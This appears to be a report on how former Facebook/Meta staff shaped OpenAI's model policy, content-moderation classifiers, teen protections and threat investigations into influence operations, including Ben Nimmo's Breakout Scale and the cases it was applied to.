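Rule writers at Facebook already had the main skill needed to write rules for AI models. Willner told his audience that the clear writing needed to direct 10,000 outsourced moderators "translates pretty well" to writing for a model. In both cases the writer has to avoid tests that the reader can't apply, such as what someone intended when they uploaded a photo. He also said that companies' published rules are more like public relations, and that their working rules are far more detailed. Willner's is the best-documented case of someone bringing a skill from social media to an AI lab, though the evidence is largely his own account, and OpenAI's researchers share the credit for the method.

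### Why 40% and 90% don't compare

Willner said that at Facebook, twelve full-time employees with a year's experience sorted images of child sexual abuse for a database that helps companies recognise such material. When they worked independently, they agreed only about 40% of the time. He also said that at OpenAI, he and some engineers had GPT-4 matching his own decisions more than 90% of the time within a week or two of getting it.

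The first figure measures agreement within a group of twelve, while the second compares one model with one man. Willner didn't say how he counted agreement. If he meant that all twelve chose the same label, 40% is less damning than it sounds. If there were two possible labels and each reviewer were right 93% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would agree on only about 42% of the items (0.93¹² ≈ 0.42).

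He also didn't say what GPT-4 was sorting, or how much of it broke the rules. If nine posts in ten are harmless, a filter that allows everything is right 90% of the time. The model's answers were checked against Willner's own judgement, so a high score shows that the model could follow his reading of the policy, which another expert might dispute.

OpenAI made a fairer comparison in 2023 and found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Models have improved a great deal since then. In 2024 Willner was already certain that they would outperform people under the real conditions of moderation work, which he called a low bar, and he suspected they would also outperform people at their best.

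### Later tools

OpenAI has since released a model built for this job, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning, whereas traditional classifiers learn a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples. Developers can download the model, supply their own rules and change them without retraining it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-made rules for protecting teenagers.

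OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, on its own products. It often launches a new model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, this kind of checking took as much as 16% of total computing power. To save computing power, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a model working from the policy text.

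Willner took the same idea to his company, Zentropi, whose model, CoPE, is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Zentropi reports in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) that the model equals or beats the accuracy of leading models across seven kinds of harm, at about 1% of their size. Zentropi trained it on policies that contradict each other, so that it has to rely on the policy it receives and can't just memorise what is usually forbidden. Samidh Chakrabarti, the lead author, ran civic integrity at Meta until 2021. He and Willner are both Facebook veterans, but neither was at a frontier lab by the time they developed CoPE.

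Models can be inconsistent too. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording, or seemingly trivial choices in training, changed a model's labels. Willner answered worries about bias by saying that a model's biases at least stay the same long enough for engineers to study them, while a moderation team's biases change with its staff. But a single model also repeats the same mistake everywhere it is used.

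### Emotional reliance and distress

During 2025 Andrea Vallone, the Model Policy founder who co-wrote the GPT-4 post, led OpenAI's research on how a model should respond to people who are in distress or too attached to it. She probably came from Facebook, which would make her a second important example. The Org's *Andrea V* describes someone in model safety at OpenAI who had been a product policy manager at Facebook, working on health, climate and recommendations. But the entry gives no surname and no stronger source confirms the connection, so her work can't count as evidence of what Facebook staff brought.

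OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows what model policy involves. Written guides set out the warning signs in a conversation, along with good and bad ways to reply, and staff use them to train the model and to score it. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated test found that the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's own guide 97% of the time, up from 50% for the version released that August. Clinicians who judged replies themselves found 42% fewer bad ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model.

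The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies. Clearer wording might resolve some of the disagreements, but others may really be about how to treat someone in distress.

In a post quoted in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026), Vallone said her subject had "almost no established precedents". If she did work at Facebook, she evidently found few precedents there. A moderator can usually judge a post by itself, but an unhealthy attachment may develop over a long series of messages, none of which breaks a rule.

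In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike. Leike had left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it put new products ahead of safety, according to The Decoder. Labs can now hire model policy experts from each other without having to recruit from social media companies.

### Adult mode and the limits of product policy

Good rules achieve little if a company can launch products over the objections of the people who wrote them. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, reportedly opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a complaint accusing her of sex discrimination, which she denies. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her views on the plan or any other issue she might have raised, according to TechSpot (2026).

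The feature has not appeared. OpenAI first postponed it to work on things that mattered to more users, a spokesperson said in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, but the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributed this to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it was concentrating on other products and wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

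Beiermeister, the head of product policy, could object but apparently couldn't stop the plan. OpenAI abandoned it two months after she left, when investors and outside advisers also opposed it, so product policy deserves little of the credit. The episode is also weak evidence of Facebook's influence. TechSpot, citing her LinkedIn profile, reports that she was on Meta's "production team", which doesn't sound like a policy job.

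Safety researchers at OpenAI had a similar experience with a much smaller request. After studying heavy users, they suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the idea made no progress for months, until accounts of severe effects on some users emerged. OpenAI has since added the reminders.

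### Simo and protections for teenagers

Fidji Simo had more power than any of the rule writers. She took charge of OpenAI's products in August 2025 as chief executive of applications, and mental health was one of her first projects. In an interview with Wired about this work, she said Meta had failed to anticipate its products' risks. She added that at OpenAI "these risks are very real", and that new features brought new safety problems every week (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*).

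She oversaw the introduction of parental controls for teenagers' accounts, which OpenAI had announced that September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). She also said OpenAI was working on software to estimate users' ages, which it began rolling out worldwide in January 2026.

Simo worked in product at Facebook, not policy, so her record shows what a product executive learned from Meta's mistakes rather than what its moderators knew. It is also uncertain whether Meta was the reason for the new protections. Any executive in her position would have felt pressure from the Senate hearings and from the lawsuits families had filed over the suicides of people who had talked to chatbots.

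In August 2026 OpenAI went further with ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically enrols every user it identifies as under 18. The chatbot must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. It also has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took the launch as an admission that OpenAI could also switch off harmful features for adults but chose not to. John Buckley, OpenAI's child-safety policy lead, may well have contributed to ChatGPT for Teens, but his role is undocumented.

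The rules didn't work as intended. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT, found failures in five key areas, and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Some of the promised safeguards did not work as OpenAI had described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This is close to Willner's point about moderation. OpenAI and its critics largely agreed on what teenagers shouldn't see, but OpenAI still couldn't get the chatbot to apply the rules reliably.

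### How much should labs borrow?

Carozza and Nossel (2025) make the fullest case for copying social media in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. Both are members of the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. They argue that platforms learned through years of scandal how to protect users, and that AI companies could avoid some of the same mistakes. They want users to be able to challenge a false or harmful answer, get a reply and reach a human in severe cases. They also want companies to take advice from truly independent experts around the world. OpenAI's mental health council fell short of this because all but one of its members were based in North America.

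They call chatbots' content policies "paper-thin". Meta publishes about 80 pages of standards for its social networks and just over three for its AI, while OpenAI's guidelines are little more than 1,000 words long. If Willner is right that published rules are a kind of public relations, though, their length is a poor guide to the rules staff actually use. The OpenAI count also seems to leave out the Model Spec, its separate public description of how its models should behave.

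Carozza and Nossel acknowledge that a platform mainly decides what to do about what its users write, while a chatbot company supplies the words itself. American law generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and most legal experts expect no such protection for chatbots. A lab therefore has a stronger legal reason to get its rules right than Facebook had. Willner noted that people who test a chatbot for weaknesses try to talk it into misbehaving over many turns, which has no real equivalent on a social network.

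A law professor at the Harvard talk objected that Willner had treated sorting as a mostly technical task, whereas applying a rule in law involves moral judgement at every step. Courts settle disputes for a time more than they find correct answers, the professor said, and people accept this because they trust the process. A model doesn't earn that trust just by applying a policy perfectly. Willner agreed that values and implementation can't be fully separated, and said that legitimacy was outside his expertise. He also expected better sorting to cause more fights about values, since the choice of rule would matter more once companies could enforce it.

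In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm limits. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Facebook's frontline moderators, by contrast, followed black-and-white rules and had almost no discretion.

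Facebook had a practical reason to limit moderators' discretion, however. Thousands of moderators would have used it in thousands of different ways. A lab can give a model more discretion because the model is a single decision-maker, even if an imperfectly consistent one. But outsiders can check a decision against a precise rule far more easily than against a value such as honesty. Exact written policies still suit the classifiers that check a model's output, and the moderators' methods have persisted most in that work.

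## What did investigators of election interference bring to OpenAI?

Ben Nimmo brought OpenAI a practised method for exposing influence operations and a scale for rating how far they spread. He had developed much of this before he joined Facebook, so only part of it comes from his work at a social media company. OpenAI's routine after an investigation is closer to Meta's. OpenAI bans the accounts, publishes what they did and passes leads to other companies.

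### Nimmo's career

Nimmo studied medieval languages and literature, reported from the Baltic states and became a NATO press officer in 2011. He began studying influence operations full-time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In November 2016 he wrote that the Kremlin appeared to be using fake and automated accounts to shift the debate over the US election. At the time, Zuckerberg was calling it "crazy" to suggest that falsehoods on Facebook could influence the result.

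Nimmo next led investigations at Graphika, a social-media research firm, where in 2019 he exposed Spamouflage, a Chinese network that hid political posts among spam. Facebook hired him in February 2021, and he became the face of its work against foreign interference in the 2022 midterm elections. He moved to OpenAI in 2024, according to Zakrzewski's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. That year he was one of a handful of people there working full-time on threat investigations, while Meta had a far larger team.

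### From linked accounts to prompts

Meta looks for networks of accounts and pages that work together under false identities to mislead people, which it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It removes them for the deception, whatever they post, so investigators concentrate on links between accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network aimed at Hungary's election. Its operators had created some pages months ahead and filled them with real news, then renamed them all at the same moment just before the campaign began. In another network, separate accounts posted identical messages within a very short time.

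Once Meta has mapped a network, it removes the accounts and watches for attempts to return. It then publishes the number of accounts, their followers and their spending on advertisements, and posts technical clues on the code-sharing site GitHub so that other companies can search for the same operators. Meta has published such findings since 2017, according to its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), so it had been doing this for four years when Nimmo arrived.

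Investigators at OpenAI start with the prompts. They can see an operator ask in Chinese for comments in colloquial English, but they have to search public websites to find out whether anyone posted the results. Prompts can also reveal an operation's plans. Operators in one Chinese case asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that set out how they planned to build convincing Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and stop Facebook from noticing the coordination.

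OpenAI can also abruptly lose sight of what a user is doing. Nimmo gave two examples in a public conversation, OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). In the first, a user who was probably linked to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for monitoring the travel of Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. OpenAI could read the proposal but couldn't tell whether anyone had built the system. In the second, OpenAI banned an influence operation in mid-2024. The operation's social-media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed with text that didn't come from OpenAI's models. Some months later, Anthropic reported that it had caught and banned the same operation.

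Anthropic also publishes threat reports, though none of the social-media policy staff it is known to have hired came from Meta's threat team. A lab can evidently adopt the practice without hiring someone like Nimmo, although Anthropic may have had OpenAI's example to follow.

### The first report

OpenAI published its first findings on 30 May 2024, about three months after Nimmo started. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covers five operations:

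- Bad Grammar, a previously unknown Russian operation, used the models to fix code for a Telegram bot and write short political comments.
- Doppelganger, also Russian, generated comments in five languages and turned news articles into Facebook posts.
- Spamouflage, the Chinese network, researched social-media activity, wrote posts and debugged code.
- The International Union of Virtual Media, from Iran, wrote and translated long articles for its website.
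- Zero Zeno was OpenAI's nickname for the work of STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel, which produced articles and comments for several platforms.

Nimmo was already familiar with Spamouflage. He had named the network and was at Meta when the company removed a large part of it.

OpenAI found that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. All five operations mixed AI-generated text with older material, and some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages. Nimmo said in NPR's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel* that the operators had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". Meta, which had also caught STOIC, had reported a day earlier that AI was not making such networks harder to disrupt.

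The evidence that audiences were small is fairly good, since anyone can count the followers and replies on a public account. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect, because an operation might have reached even fewer people without AI. OpenAI also admitted that it doesn't always know how people distribute its models' output, and it could report only the operations it had caught. "What you have is what we've got so far," Nimmo said. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* pointed to a Russian fake-news operation that reportedly used OpenAI's tools, and to open models that outsiders would find harder to monitor.

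Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, had a different concern. He told Zakrzewski that Nimmo works for a corporation and "has certain incentives to downplay the impact".

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI judges an operation's impact using a scale that Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve and can't easily measure whether it changed anyone's behaviour. Nimmo explains in *The Breakout Scale* that the scale relies on evidence they can observe: where the material appeared, which communities it reached and who repeated it.

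| Category | How far the operation spread | A case OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", from China, June 2026 |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Highest score in the May 2024 report |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute, from Russia, August 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeated it | – |
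| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or similar figures repeated it | Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | It set off a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | – |

Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale, the best-known tool in OpenAI's threat reports, at Graphika, not at Meta. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) appeared three months before Facebook hired him. Facebook did have some connection with the work, since it had given Nimmo data for his wider research and donated to Brookings.

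A score on the scale describes the whole operation, so it doesn't isolate what AI contributed. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for campaigns that try to go viral but finds it limited for those that don't need wide exposure. For example, harassing messages that only one dissident reads would score low even if they frightened that person into silence.

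### Data centres

In June 2026 OpenAI reported two Chinese operations that targeted American debates about technology. The first, which it called Data Center Bandwagon, produced comments and comic strips saying that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second, Tech and Tariffs, attacked US trade policy with cartoons of Donald Trump. OpenAI linked it to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

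OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives Tech and Tariffs a score of one and reports no evidence of meaningful breakout for the data-centre campaign. Nimmo told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that China was trying to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). A recent poll had found that 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

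OpenAI had more at stake here than in 2024, because it needs data centres and a report of Chinese meddling could make genuine opponents look like dupes. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) described an effect that OpenAI hadn't found, though Bloomberg noted that the company's claim echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry. OpenAI published the announcement under "Global Affairs", the name of its lobbying department, but had published the first report under "Security". Nimmo worded the claim carefully to limit it, but the choice of what to publicise still suited the company.

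The report also draws on experience from outside social media, comparing the attacks on OpenAI with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth mining companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had helped expose those campaigns, and Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang came from the institute. OpenAI (2026) listed him and Nimmo as joint presenters of the findings. Zhang may well have suggested the comparison.

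### When OpenAI tipped off Meta

The best evidence that OpenAI's investigations help a social-media company came two months later, on 25 August, when OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. It claimed famous scholars as its experts, but 34 of 36 articles that OpenAI checked had come from elsewhere on the internet.

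A mistranslation helped expose the operators. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours. Nimmo is known for finding this kind of clue. At Graphika he had traced strange text in fake accounts' biographies to an e-book of *Dracula*. He speaks Russian and German, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) doesn't name the person who noticed the phrase.

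OpenAI could see that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the website, and that the website's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. After reviewing information from OpenAI, Meta found the part of the operation on its own services. It removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts, whose operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements. Some of the Instagram accounts showed AI-generated "analysts" talking to the camera. Meta published these details in a threat report on 27 August, and Axios covered the report that day in *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

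Neither OpenAI nor Meta could have described the whole operation from its own records. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category 3, mostly because of Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while Meta counted only about 200 followers for the Facebook pages and a similar number on Instagram. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute disputed press coverage of the findings in an unsigned statement. She wants AI labs to report on such operations routinely, as social-media companies did.

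Nimmo's former colleagues at Meta may have made it easier for OpenAI to contact the company. But in its report, Meta also credits tips from an American centre on elder fraud, so useful leads don't have to come from a former Meta employee.

### A wider reach in October 2026

OpenAI's early finding that AI-assisted operations reached few people has looked less certain since October 2026, when the company reported on Russian operators who used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. The operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. After a Polish website repeated the story, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's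 admirers from entry.

OpenAI scored the operation in Category 5, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT had mostly done the paperwork, so the high score is weak evidence of the power of AI propaganda. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time is better evidence. Its operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles by seven invented authors, and small news outlets and websites published almost 100 of them. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, said an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

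OpenAI also found that stories placed in established media reached more people than campaigns run through fake social-media accounts. Meta's skill at linking fake accounts to one another is less useful against an invented freelance journalist who has an email address and good English.

### Waite and the election rules

Becky Waite helped create Facebook's worldwide civic policies and its products for voters, then directed Meta's work on the 2022 US elections. According to Aspen Digital, she leads the election, rapid-response and operations teams at OpenAI. Her experience fits the job closely, but her part in any particular OpenAI rule is undocumented.

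Meta's and OpenAI's rules against covert interference both prohibit deception, so neither company has to decide whether the opinions are acceptable. OpenAI defines an influence operation as an attempt to manipulate opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. A single person could meet that definition, whereas Meta's rule requires a coordinated network.

Meta also has rules for political advertising, which the Russian network in Hungary evaded by not declaring its advertisements as political. In the European Union, Meta bans advertisements containing material that its partner fact-checkers have rated false. OpenAI can intervene earlier, by having the model refuse. In the data-centre case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it wrote the comments about electricity prices. Those comments would have been unobjectionable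 from an honest user, so in such cases OpenAI has to find out who is asking.

### Can outsiders check the findings?

Days after OpenAI's first report, the researchers Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta called for AI companies to be more open about how propagandists use their tools, in an opinion article listed on CSET's page *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024). Their main concern was that outsiders need data to check a company's claims. Before Musk bought it, Twitter released sets of posts from state-linked accounts. Meta now gives approved researchers access to an archive of data from the networks it removes.

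OpenAI shares technical clues with other companies, and its public reports include screenshots and the names of websites and channels. Outsiders can use these to look for the operators' posts. They can't check the prompts, which are often the main evidence that the operators used ChatGPT, or see the cases OpenAI decided not to publish. Releasing prompts would be harder than releasing public posts, because prompts come from private conversations and may contain other people's personal details.

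Even limited disclosure has led to one correction. In October 2024 OpenAI put the Russian operation Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI had overstated the operation's reach, the opposite of the error Linvill had warned about.
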